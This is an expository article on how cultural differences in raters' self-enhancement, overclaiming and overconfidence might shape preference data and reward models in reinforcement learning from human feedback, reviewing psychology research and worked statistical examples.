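# Cultural variation in rater self-enhancement and its effects on AI preference data

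## Self-enhancement and the training of AI models on human judgments

Self-enhancement is the tendency to see or present oneself more favourably than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and much of their debate is about whether people in some countries overrate themselves more than people in others. The debate is now relevant to AI because developers train language models partly on the judgments of raters, people in many countries who compare or score AI answers. If raters differ in how highly they think of their own judgment, this may affect which answers they mark as good.

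In a hypothetical case, a rater in Canada and a rater in Japan compare two AI answers to a question about how well a heat pump warms a house at twenty degrees below zero. Answer A gives an unqualified verdict, while Answer B gives a range and explains what the result depends on. Neither rater knows much about heat pumps. The Canadian feels sure within seconds that A is right and marks it "much better". The Japanese rater hesitates, suspects they are missing some relevant knowledge, and marks A "slightly better" because it sounds like the work of an expert. The two reactions could plausibly be reversed, since a national average reveals little about any one person. In either case, each rater's view of their own knowledge affected the vote, but a dataset that stores only the winner shows two identical votes for A.

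### The motive and the effect

Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Self-Enhancement*, use the term at four levels: an observed effect, an ongoing process, a personality trait and an underlying motive. For rating data, the most important distinction is between the motive, which is the wish to think well of oneself, and the effect, which is an inflated self-rating. Each can occur without the other. People tend to rate themselves above average at riding a bicycle and below average at riding a unicycle, apparently because they think about how hard the task would be for them and neglect that it is about as hard for everyone else. The wish to think well of oneself plays no obvious part in this. Conversely, someone who badly wants to be good at something may seek out a hard test instead of praise, and a questionnaire given that day would show no inflation.

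The standard example of self-enhancement is the better-than-average effect, most people's tendency to rate themselves above the average person. In *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) pooled 124 articles with more than 950,000 participants and found an average gap of 0.78 standard deviations in favour of the self. They also cite a University of Nebraska survey in which 94% of the faculty called themselves above-average teachers, and a survey of about a million American school students in which 85% thought they got along with others better than average.

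Researchers disagree about how much of the better-than-average effect comes from the self-enhancement motive. Kim, Kwon and Chiu (2017), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect Is Observed Because…*, argue that people often take "average" to mean somebody below the middle of the range, so they can rate themselves above average without flattering themselves. Zell and colleagues accept that such cognitive causes contribute but think them insufficient. The effect survives when people rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, it grew in one experiment after participants received bad news about their intelligence, and people will bet money on their own superiority. The evidence favours a mixture of causes, so an auditor who asks raters to compare themselves with "the average rater" will pick up some self-regard and some differences in how people read the word "average", which could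 also vary between languages.

Many people who think they are above average are right, so the better-than-average effect shows a bias in a group but not in any particular person. Self-enhancement also differs from self-esteem, because a person can have a very good opinion of themselves and be correct, as Zell, Stockus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self‐enhancement and physical health*. A rater who knows heat pumps, for example, can be both confident and good at rating answers about them.

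Self-effacement is the opposite tendency, to present oneself less favourably than the evidence warrants, often out of modesty. The LibreTexts textbook entry *Self Enhancement and Self Effacement* describes it as downplaying one's virtues and associates it with Asian samples, but warns that most of the studies come from Japan and China alone. Sedikides and Gregg distinguish public self-enhancement, which is partly meant for others to see and which an audience can encourage or inhibit, from the private kind. Self-effacement may also be only public, so a rater who modestly ticks "fair" for their own expertise on a recruitment form may still judge answers with complete confidence.

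Heine and Hamamura (2007), in *In Search of East Asian Self-Enhancement*, put the average difference in self-enhancement between Westerners and East Asians at 0.84 standard deviations, but Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026), in *On being better than average in values*, found that people favoured themselves over others in the United States, China, Malaysia and Israel. Overclaiming (claiming to know things one does not know) and overconfidence are closely related to self-enhancement, and they are closer to what a rater does when faced with an unfamiliar subject.

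### From judgments to a trained model

The usual way to train AI models on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe three stages in *Position*. First, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The records of these choices are called preference data. Second, another model, the reward model, learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a score. Third, developers adjust the language model so that its answers receive high scores from the reward model.

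Much depends on the form the raters fill in. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes some forms that offer five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Others have offered eight options with no tie, so an undecided rater has to pick a side. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a choice of A or B before training the reward model. In the heat-pump case, that step discards "much" and "slightly", the only recorded difference between the two raters. Lambert adds that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the other one.

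The formula that most often connects choices to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the reward $r_A$ and answer B the reward $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Training works in reverse, searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

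The formula has a reward for each answer but no term for the rater. As another chapter of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains, the formula assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. If half the raters feel sure and choose A nine times in ten, while the other half have no idea and in effect toss a coin, together they choose A 70% of the time, and the fitted difference in reward is 0.85. From the sure half alone, it would be 2.2. The reward model learns the same difference whether the sure half were experts or merely self-assured.

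Some models skip part of this three-stage process. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Developers also use AI systems to make some of the comparisons, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models. That limits what anyone can say about the size of a rater effect in a commercial product.

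### Choices and scores

Raters may also score each answer, say from 1 to 10, and differences in how severely they score can then change which answer comes out ahead. Suppose one rater gives A a 9 and B a 7, while a more severe rater gives A a 6 and B a 4. Both prefer A by two points. Now suppose that each rater sees only one answer. If the severe rater gives A a 6 and the lenient rater gives B a 7, B comes out ahead, although both would have ranked it second. Raters in a country where people score generously can therefore raise the standing of whatever answers they happen to receive.

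Pairwise choice removes this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, stresses that the Bradley–Terry objective needs no absolute scores, only a correct ranking of each pair. But pairwise choice only cancels out habits that move both scores by the same amount. A rater who gives extra credit for a confident tone will choose differently from one who does not, and the same textbook warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

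Choices also lose information that scores keep. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, trained models on toxicity ratings in several formats and found that a five-point scale reduced toxic output about 22% more than an agree-or-disagree version of the same ratings. The raters scored single answers, so the result bears on coarse scales in general and only indirectly on pairwise choice. Choices and scores are not interchangeable either. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 finding that people will choose A over B and yet score B higher. An auditor has to know which question the raters answered before looking for cultural differences in a dataset.

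### Four links from culture to model behaviour

Cultural differences in self-enhancement can alter an AI model only if culture affects how people see themselves, a rater's self-view affects the labels they give, those labels change the reward model, and the reward model changes the language model's behavior. No published study appears to test all four links together. The case for an effect rests on separate findings, mostly from research on other questions, and the links differ considerably in strength.

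Researchers have studied the first link, from culture to self-view, the longest, and the second, from self-view to label, hardly at all. The closest evidence for the second comes from *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people learning to label attempts at social influence in text. With practice, their perceived competence rose by 0.57 standard deviations and their self-confidence by 0.39, while their average certainty about individual labels rose from 3.67 to 3.92. So self-view and stated certainty can rise together. But practice may have raised both, and perhaps actual skill as well, and greater certainty about a label doesn't necessarily mean choosing a different one. The same people also rated their performance on the task lower at the end than at the start, which suggests that self-view is less of a single quantity than the chain implies.

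There is also reason to expect the second link to matter most where raters know least. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research in which people without an opinion gave one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They found that removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It is less clear how self-enhancement would affect answers given without a real opinion. A rater with a high opinion of their own knowledge might trust a first impression, while a self-effacing one might defer to whichever answer sounds authoritative, and in the heat-pump case both would choose A. Raters in two countries may also disagree for a reason unrelated to self-view, since "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) offers another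 possible explanation, the rater's temporary state while working, and proposes ways to audit for it.

Evidence on the third link is better. In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when their recorded preferences had been swapped, and reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in the usual test scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found signs that reward models can rely on superficial features of answers more than people do, amplifying slight biases in the data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) tunes reward models on preferences from one country at a time, for seven countries including Chile and New Zealand. Self-enhancement is one of many possible reasons these preferences could differ.

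*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) gives evidence against a strong version of the third link. It compared the opinions that reward models favour with those of various social groups, and found that the level of agreement depended more on the reward model than on the group. Differences in design and training data between reward models may therefore outweigh a modest difference between raters. The models did, however, favour some groups' opinions over others' somewhat consistently.

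The study by Ali and colleagues is the closest to a test of the whole chain. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, had them rate AI answers to prompts about gender, and tuned seven models on the ratings of different groups using DPO, which combines the third and fourth links. Models tuned on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models tuned on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale, and models tuned on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', by 0.049. These effects are small compared with the 0.242 reduction in toxicity from tuning on everyone's ratings, but they held across the seven models.

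The study compared models trained on ratings from groups that differed in gender, politics and ethnicity. It did not train separate models on American and German ratings or measure how the raters saw themselves. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. In each case, the model trained on the more favorable ratings did worse on that quality. A plausible explanation is that training on lenient ratings changes a model less. If self-enhancing raters are more lenient or more severe than self-effacing ones, cultural differences in self-enhancement could affect models in the same way, but nobody has yet measured whether they are.

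## How much self-enhancement differs between cultures

Most research on culture and self-enhancement compares East Asians with Westerners, often university students in Japan or China with students in North America. Two groups of researchers have disagreed about the results for more than twenty years. Steven Heine of the University of British Columbia and his collaborators argue that East Asians have little or no drive to self-enhance. Constantine Sedikides of the University of Southampton and his collaborators argue that everyone has the drive and that culture changes only how people express it. Neither group studied people who rate AI answers, so any conclusion about preference labels is an inference from their work.

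### The gap between Westerners and East Asians

Heine and Hamamura searched in 2005 for published studies that compared self-enhancement in Westerners and East Asians. They found 91 comparisons, with about 30,000 participants and 30 methods. Some methods compare people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the average person. Others compare self-ratings with ratings by peers, count how many successes and failures people remember, or record how long people persist at a task after failing. Westerners self-enhanced more in 88 of the 91 comparisons, and the average gap was 0.84 standard deviations. The only statistically significant result in the other direction comes from the SARS epidemic, when Chinese participants were more optimistic than Canadians about their own chances of avoiding the disease.

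The figure of 0.84 is an effect size known as $d$. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{West}} - M_{\text{East Asia}}}{s}.$$

Dividing by the spread makes results from questionnaires with different scales comparable. Heine and Hamamura follow a convention of calling any value above 0.7 large.

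The study also tested whether each group self-enhanced at all, for example by rating themselves above the average person. Westerners did, with an average effect of 0.87, compared with 0.52 for East Asians living in North America (whom the study calls Asian Americans) and −0.01 for East Asians in Asia. The near-zero average in Asia combines 22 results that showed self-enhancement and 24 that showed self-criticism. Which of the two appeared depended largely on the method used.

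| Method | Westerners | East Asians |
|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself against the average person | 1.31 | 0.38 |
| Judging one's own risk of bad events against the average person's | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Twelve other methods | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| All methods | 0.87 | −0.01 |

Methods that produced high scores in one group tended to produce high scores in the other, with a correlation of 0.70, so the gap between the groups changed much less than the scores did. The wording of a rater questionnaire can determine whether Japanese raters appear to overrate themselves, but it will probably have less influence on how they compare with Canadian raters.

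Of the 91 comparisons, 42 used general scales of self-esteem and similar traits, which have no benchmark for accuracy. Including them doesn't change the overall figure much, because the 46 comparisons that tested for a bias produced almost the same gap, 0.83. But only a few of those 46 compared people's opinion of themselves with an outside measure such as their actual grades. Most of this research is therefore better evidence of how favourably people rate themselves relative to others than of how wrong they are.

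### What a gap of 0.84 means for one rater

A large gap between averages is compatible with a great deal of overlap between individuals. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. If an auditor picks one Westerner and one East Asian at random, the difference between their scores averages 0.84 standard deviations and has a spread of $\sqrt{2}$, because both people vary. The chance that the Westerner has the higher score is

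$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.84}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.594) \approx 0.72,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With no difference between the groups, the answer would be 0.50. In 28% of such pairs, then, the East Asian self-enhances more than the Westerner, and about one East Asian in five scores above the Western average.

Under the same assumptions, group membership accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores in a pool with equal numbers from each group. The rest is variation among people within each group. An auditor guessing a rater's group from the score alone would be right about 66% of the time. The gap between Westerners and Asian Americans is 0.33, and if one person were picked at random from each group, the Westerner would score higher only 59% of the time.

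A rater's country is therefore a poor substitute for measuring that rater's self-enhancement. A correction that treated every Japanese rater as self-effacing would be wrong about many of them. An average difference between countries could still matter in a dataset with thousands of raters, because averaging tends to cancel out individual differences but not a shared tendency.

### The case that everyone self-enhances

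Sedikides, Gaertner and Cai (2015), in *On the Panculturality of Self-enhancement and Self-protection Motivation*, accept that East Asians often display less self-enhancement than Westerners. But they argue that people everywhere want to think well of themselves, and do so on the qualities that their own culture values. They compare this motive to hunger, saying that culture can affect how much people eat but not how hungry they get.

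The best-known evidence is an experiment by Sedikides, Gaertner and Toguchi, published in 2003. American and Japanese participants imagined joining a 16-person business task force and spent ten minutes writing down ideas for solving its problems. They then compared themselves with the group's typical member on individualistic traits, such as "independent" and "original", and collectivistic traits, such as "cooperative" and "loyal". The Americans favoured themselves more on the individualistic traits and the Japanese more on the collectivistic ones. A second experiment, with Americans only, found the same difference between people who saw themselves as independent and people who defined themselves through their ties to others. The difference followed from how important each person considered the trait.

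Heine criticised this work, and in 2005 Sedikides, Gaertner and Vevea answered with a meta-analysis. They pooled studies in which people compared themselves with someone else on traits whose importance researchers had already established. Westerners again self-enhanced on individualistic traits and East Asians on collectivistic ones.

The 2015 account adds modesty norms to explain why East Asians often appear not to self-enhance. Chinese children in one study thought it moral to play down a good deed and even to lie about having done it. If modesty hides the motive to self-enhance, the motive should show when there is less pressure to be modest. Sedikides and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did. When Kudo and Numazaki assured Japanese participants that their answers were anonymous and confidential, the participants took more responsibility for their successes than for their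 failures. Chou found that Chinese participants attributed their academic achievements to ability and effort in a competitive setting, but to luck in a cooperative one. When Cai and colleagues adjusted for people's answers to a modesty questionnaire, the difference in self-esteem between East Asians and Westerners disappeared.

That last result is weaker than it looks. One question on the modesty questionnaire is whether people find it difficult to talk about their strengths. People with a low opinion of their abilities might well say yes, so adjusting for modesty could remove a real difference in self-view along with differences in politeness. The experiments that changed the setting are better evidence because they altered the pressure to be modest and observed what people did.

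Gaertner, Sedikides and Cai tried to measure the motive more directly by asking Chinese and American participants what they would like to hear from friends, parents, teachers and classmates. Both groups most wanted to hear that they were great and how they could become better. Both found being told they were average about as unwelcome as hearing nothing. This is good evidence that people in both countries want praise, but not that both groups believe they deserve it to the same degree. A rater's belief in their own judgment is more likely to affect a label than a wish for compliments.

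Sedikides and colleagues also support their case with a finding that is closer to what raters do. Lalwani, Shavitt and Johnson gave East Asians and Westerners two scales that measure different ways of presenting oneself favorably. East Asians scored higher on the scale for claims of spotless conduct, such as never having dropped litter. Westerners scored higher on the other, which includes statements such as "I am very confident of my judgments" and a claim that one's first impressions of people usually turn out to be right. Sedikides and colleagues treat the two patterns as equal self-enhancement in different forms. That may be correct about motives, but the two forms would not affect preference data equally, because trust in one's own first impression seems much more likely to matter there than a claim never to litter.

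### Disputed studies and the trouble with "average"

Heine's *Where Is the Evidence for Pancultural Self-Enhancement?* (2005) questioned whether the task-force experiment had measured self-enhancement at all. The experiment's list of individualistic behaviours included screaming at one's group and engaging in open conflict with it. Participants counted as self-enhancing if they said they were more likely than others to do such things, although the experimenters had not shown that anybody thought the behaviours desirable. The Japanese participants were also studying in America and answered in English, and earlier research had linked both to higher self-enhancement. Heine concluded that the experiment showed what was already accepted, that Americans are more individualistic than Japanese people.

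The dispute over the meta-analyses is about which studies to count. Heine, Kitayama and Hamamura took the eight articles that Sedikides, Gaertner and Vevea used, added six more, and reached the opposite conclusion. In the larger set, Westerners self-enhanced more on traits they considered important and East Asians did not. The smaller set included only studies in which people compared themselves with others. It left out, for example, an experiment in which Japanese participants considered a task more important if they had failed at it, while Westerners considered it more important if they had succeeded. Sedikides and his colleagues replied in 2007 that their conclusion held once the analysis included the factors their theory treats as relevant. Limiting the analysis to comparisons with others keeps the studies close to the theory, but makes the conclusion depend on one kind of measurement.

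Heine's main objection is to measuring self-enhancement by asking people to compare themselves with the average member of a group. People tend to rate almost any individual above the average of its group, including strangers picked at random and, in one experiment, a randomly chosen soap fragrance. A wish to flatter oneself cannot explain those ratings, so the same tendency could inflate self-ratings even without such a wish.

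Hamamura, Heine and Takemoto asked Japanese and Canadian participants to rate themselves, the average person and a random stranger. Both groups rated themselves above the average person. The Canadians also rated themselves above the stranger, but the Japanese rated themselves below the stranger. Heine and Hamamura report a similar change in studies where people estimated their risk of misfortune. Japanese participants were optimistic when they compared themselves with the average student (0.76) but pessimistic when the comparison was with a sibling (−0.53). Westerners were optimistic in both cases, but much less so when compared with a sibling (0.29) than with the average student (1.26).

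In reply, Sedikides and colleagues point out that the better-than-average effect is stronger for traits that people consider important, can control and cannot easily check against facts. General difficulty in thinking about averages would not explain that pattern. This shows that the effect partly reflects a motive to self-enhance, as Heine and Hamamura agree, at least for Westerners. But the supporting experiments were done largely in Western laboratories, and the disagreement is about whether the motive is as strong in East Asia.

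An auditor can reduce the problems with comparisons to an average person by asking raters to compare themselves with a specific person, such as the rater whose labels appear next to their own. East Asian raters might then also look more self-critical than most published studies of the better-than-average effect suggest.

### Modest answers and private beliefs

The two camps agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Both accept that East Asians tend to describe themselves more modestly, and Heine also believes that people everywhere want to be good by the standards of their own culture. They still disagree about whether the modest descriptions are sincere. This matters for preference data because if raters are modest only in how they describe themselves, their modesty may not affect the labels.

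Heine and Hamamura argue that Japanese self-criticism is not just politeness, citing two sets of experiments in which participants had little reason to be polite. In one, participants worked through test data to find out whether they had done better or worse than someone else. The Japanese needed more data to conclude that they had done better, and the Canadians needed more to conclude that they had done worse. In the other, Japanese participants who were alone in a room spent their time on tasks likely to expose their weaknesses, while North Americans chose tasks likely to show their strengths. Japanese participants were more self-critical in these experiments than in questionnaires, with an average effect of −0.69 compared with 0.04. If they were only being polite, they should have been more self-critical in the questionnaires. Heine and Hamamura add that Westerners might be the insincere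 ones, feigning confidence.

Experiments that pay participants for accuracy support Sedikides's view. Yamagishi and colleagues had Japanese and American participants take a test and then say whether they had done better or worse than average. The Japanese tended to be modest and the Americans to overrate themselves, but the difference disappeared when the researchers paid for accurate answers.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses*, measured self-enhancement with bets instead of self-descriptions. They gave 107 European Canadians, 122 Asian Canadians and 109 Koreans ten tasks, including riddles, mathematical questions and finding differences between two pictures. Before each task, participants could bet that they would succeed, winning a dollar if they did and losing one if they didn't. If they declined, a coin toss decided whether they won or lost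 the dollar, so the bet was worth taking only if they thought they had a better than even chance. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they lost bets they had taken, which would suggest overconfidence, or turned down bets they could have won, which would suggest excessive modesty. A second study, with 74 European Canadians and 66 Asian Canadians who had no chance to try the tasks beforehand, also found no difference.

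Kim and colleagues made the first study large enough to detect a gap of 0.5, so a gap of 0.84 should have been visible unless ten yes-or-no bets are too crude a measure. The Koreans succeeded more often than the Canadians, which left them less room for overconfidence, but the result was the same without the tasks on which the groups' success rates differed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the money and the time to think may have made everyone more realistic.

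These results suggest that much of the gap in questionnaires depends on the conditions in which people answer, but they do not show which conditions resemble a rater's work. Rating is private, like Heine's experiments, and involves judging unfamiliar material, like the betting tasks, but raters seldom bet money on each comparison. An auditor can still expect cultural differences to look larger when people rate their own ability on an unpaid form than when they take a test that rewards accurate self-assessment.

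### Competence, morality and values

Later work supports the idea that self-enhancement depends on the trait, though not always in the way Sedikides predicted. Ding and Sugiura (2024), in *The psychological mechanisms of the better-than-average effect*, asked Japanese adults in their twenties to rate themselves and the average person of their age and sex on 80 adjectives. The 678 people included in the analysis rated themselves as less immoral than average by 0.38 standard deviations, but also as less capable by 0.19 and more incompetent by 0.20. Their ratings of themselves and the average person did not clearly differ on positive moral traits.

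These results partly support both sides. The young adults showed no single level of self-enhancement, which Sedikides would expect. But they rated their competence below average even on the type of question that Heine says inflates self-ratings. Judging an answer about heat pumps requires competence more than virtue, so the competence results are more relevant to rating work. However, Ding and Sugiura studied only one country and excluded almost half of the 1,272 people they recruited, mostly for careless or hurried answers.

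Self-enhancement about values appears to be similar in individualistic and collectivistic cultures, according to a study by Elster and colleagues. They showed 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia short portraits of people with different goals in life, and asked how much each portrait resembled themselves and how much it resembled most other people. The researchers divided participants into three groups by how much they cared about each value. Those who cared most rated the value higher for themselves than for others, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations in both the United States and China and 0.33 in Malaysia. A sample of Israeli students, who filled in a different questionnaire, averaged 0.92.

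Part of this result comes from how participants were grouped. People selected because they care a great deal about kindness will usually think they care about it more than others do, and they may be right. Averages for whole samples avoid this problem, and they differ more between countries. On benevolence, Americans rated themselves 0.52 points above most other people on a six-point scale, the Chinese 0.22 points and Malaysians only 0.01. People in all three countries thought that others cared more about power than they did themselves, by 1.08 points in the United States, 0.58 in China and 0.89 in Malaysia. People in each country favoured themselves on at least one value, but Americans did so most on both. The study is good evidence that some self-enhancement occurs in China and Malaysia, but weaker evidence that it is equally strong everywhere.

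### One's own score and one's standing among others

Research on young children suggests that some of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Xia, Poorthuis and colleagues (2021), in *Young children's overestimation of performance*, asked 101 Chinese and 98 Dutch children aged four and five to predict how far they could throw a heavy ball and how many of 15 pictures they could remember. On average, the children predicted a throw of 248 centimetres but managed 122, and expected to remember 6.4 pictures but remembered 4.0. The researchers found no difference between the countries in how much children overestimated themselves.

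They then showed each child a video of another child doing the same tasks. To make the comparison fair, they matched the other child's results to those of the child watching. The Chinese children predicted that the other child would remember 9.1 pictures and that they themselves would remember 6.9. The Dutch children predicted 6.9 for the other child and 7.3 for themselves, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Chinese children thus overestimated their own memory but still expected to remember less than the other child.

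The result fits Heine's argument that East Asian self-criticism appears when people compare themselves with a particular person, and Sedikides's argument that an inflated view of one's own abilities is not unique to the West. It comes from only one preschool in Wenzhou and six Dutch schools, and Xia and colleagues note that East Asian children learn early to present themselves modestly. Some of the Chinese children may have been polite about the child in the video. Even so, an auditor who asks raters "How many of your labels are correct?" may rank countries differently from one who asks "Are you more accurate than other raters?"

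### Explanations other than East and West

East Asia and North America differ in many ways, so comparing them alone cannot show what causes the gap in self-enhancement. The usual explanation is that Western cultures are individualistic while East Asian cultures are collectivistic, meaning that East Asian cultures put more weight on a person's ties and duties to a group. But some countries outside Asia are also collectivistic, and Sedikides and colleagues give Chile and Serbia as examples. Kim and colleagues suggest studying Arab cultures, which combine strong group ties with self-assertion. If Arab participants self-enhanced as much as North Americans, strong group ties alone could not explain East Asian modesty, and specific norms of modesty would become a more likely explanation.

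Self-enhancement also varies with setting within a single culture. Heine notes that East Asians who live in the West, or who answer in English, tend to self-enhance more than compatriots who answer at home in their own language. People who emigrate may differ from those who stay, so the higher self-enhancement among emigrants does not prove that living abroad causes it. The effect of language is a more immediate concern for AI developers, because a rater in Seoul who fills in an English form may describe themselves differently from the people in published Korean studies. Differences between countries may also come from response styles, which are habitual ways of using rating scales.

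In *Economic Inequality Is Linked to Biased Self-Perception*, Loughnan, Kuppens and colleagues (2011) measured the better-than-average effect in 15 countries. They found it in all of them, but it was larger where incomes were more unequal. Inequality predicted the differences between countries better than individualism did. Competition is a plausible reason, since people have more to gain from seeing and presenting themselves as superior when the rewards for being near the top are large. The United States is both more individualistic and more unequal than Japan, so the comparison between them, on which much of the older debate relies, cannot separate the effects of inequality and individualism.

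The finding is a reason to doubt that collectivism explains all the differences in self-enhancement between countries, but it doesn't establish that inequality causes self-enhancement. The comparison has only 15 data points, one per country, and unequal societies differ from equal ones in wealth, schooling and much else.

### Africa, South Asia and Latin America

Heine and Hamamura searched only for studies of East Asians and Westerners, so the 91 comparisons in their meta-analysis provide no estimates for Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The later studies of bets, children, adjectives and values do not cover these regions either, because their participants lived in Canada, South Korea, China, the Netherlands, Japan, the United States, Malaysia and Israel. Loughnan and colleagues included Peru and South Africa, but one sample from a country is weak evidence about people across that country,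 and weaker evidence about its continent.

The East Asian results can't be assumed to hold in every culture classified as collectivistic. Chile, for example, is collectivistic by the classification that Sedikides and colleagues use, but it also has high income inequality. If collectivism reduces self-enhancement, Chilean raters should be relatively modest, but if inequality increases it, they should rate themselves highly. Both predictions are guesses until someone measures the raters, and an auditor with raters in Lagos or Hyderabad has even less evidence.

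## Measuring overclaiming and overconfidence, and what the measures show by country

Two kinds of test check people's views of themselves against an outside standard, which most studies comparing Westerners with East Asians lacked. In an overclaiming test, people say which terms they know from a list that includes invented ones. In an overconfidence test, people estimate how well they did at a task, and the researcher compares the estimate with the result. An auditor could give either test to raters anywhere. But researchers have given them mostly to students, and no published study appears to connect the scores with the labels raters produce.

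### How invented terms reveal overclaiming

Psychologists usually measure overclaiming by asking people how familiar they are with each term on a list from one field. About a fifth of the terms are foils, which are made up. A list for raters who judge answers about heat pumps could mix "refrigerant" and "reversing valve" with the foil "thermal parity coil". Foils help distinguish someone who knows a lot from someone who says yes to everything, since both would claim to know the real terms.

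The calculation comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every term gives a person some feeling of familiarity. Real terms feel more familiar on average, but an invented term can sound right and a real one can be new. The person claims to know a term if the feeling is stronger than some personal threshold. Two numbers then describe the answers:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

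Here $H$ is the share of real terms that the person claims to know, and $F$ is the share of foils. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the person tells real terms from foils. The bias, $c$, measures how readily they claim to know terms of either kind, and is negative for people who claim freely and positive for cautious people.

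Suppose rater A claims to know 90% of the real terms and 40% of the foils, while rater B claims 60% and 10%. Their scores are

$$d'_A = 1.28 - (-0.25) = 1.53, \qquad c_A = -\frac{1.28 - 0.25}{2} \approx -0.51,$$

$$d'_B = 0.25 - (-1.28) = 1.53, \qquad c_B = -\frac{0.25 - 1.28}{2} \approx +0.51.$$

A and B are equally good at telling real terms from invented ones. They differ only in how familiar a term must feel before they say they know it. On a form without invented terms, A would appear to know 50% more terms than B.

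Some researchers score only the foils as a shortcut, but that score also depends on how much the rater knows. Suppose two raters both have a bias of exactly zero, but one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other, who knows more, has a sensitivity of 2. The first will claim 31% of the foils and the second 16%, so a foil-only score makes the less knowledgeable rater look more boastful.

Short lists are also unreliable for judging individuals. With three foils, a person who tends to claim 40% of them has a 22% chance of claiming none, and a person who tends to claim 10% has a 27% chance of claiming at least one. With 20 foils, an auditor who flagged anyone claiming five or more would miss only about 5% of people who tend to claim 40% and wrongly flag about 4% of people who tend to claim 10%. Three foils can be enough to compare averages over thousands of people but are too few to screen individual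 raters.

### What 15-year-olds claim to know

The largest body of overclaiming data comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. In the 2012 questionnaire, students rated their familiarity with 16 mathematical terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Thirteen were real, such as "cosine" and "linear equation". The other three, "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction", were invented.

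In *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data*, Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2023) compared the answers of 40,550 students in nine English-speaking countries, counting the four parts of the United Kingdom separately. They combined the answers on the three foils into a scale with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The United States and Canada scored highest, at about 0.2. Australia, New Zealand, England and Wales were 0.15 to 0.20 lower. Ireland, Northern Ireland and Scotland scored lowest, with Northern Ireland at −0.11 and Scotland at −0.21.

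The average score of American students is thus about 0.4 standard deviations above that of Scottish students, or about half the gap of 0.84 between Westerners and East Asians in the questionnaire research. A randomly chosen American student would score higher than a randomly chosen Scottish student roughly 61% of the time. The two countries share a language and much of their culture, and older research would have put both in the same "Western" group.

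The order of the countries is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Jerrim summarised an earlier version of the analysis for FFT Education Datalab, an English research group, and that version ranked the countries in almost the same order. But it used a different statistical model to combine the three answers, and it put Canada 0.73 standard deviations above Scotland. Both versions score only the foils, so differences in mathematical knowledge may account for part of the gaps.

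Differences within countries were almost as large as differences between them. Boys overclaimed more than girls in all nine countries, usually by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Students from the richest quarter of families overclaimed more than students from the poorest quarter, by almost 0.3 in New Zealand and by less than 0.15 in England and Canada. Immigrants in New Zealand and Northern Ireland overclaimed more than students born there, by 0.3 to 0.4, but the two groups did not differ in the United States. If a company's raters are mostly men in one country and mostly women in another, the gap in overclaiming between the two pools may have little to do with nationality.

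Vonkova, Papajoanu and Stipek (2018), in *Enhancing the Cross-Cultural Comparability of Self-Reports Using the Overclaiming Technique*, used the same survey to compare 275,904 students in 64 countries and economies. They separated accuracy, which is the ability to tell real terms from foils, from exaggeration, which is the overall tendency to claim familiarity with both. Accuracy was high in East Asia and low in South and Central America. Exaggeration was high in Southern Europe and low in Western Europe. South Korea and Finland combined high accuracy with low exaggeration, while Indonesia and Albania combined low accuracy with high exaggeration. Macao and Turkey were high on both measures, and Luxembourg and Sweden were low on both.

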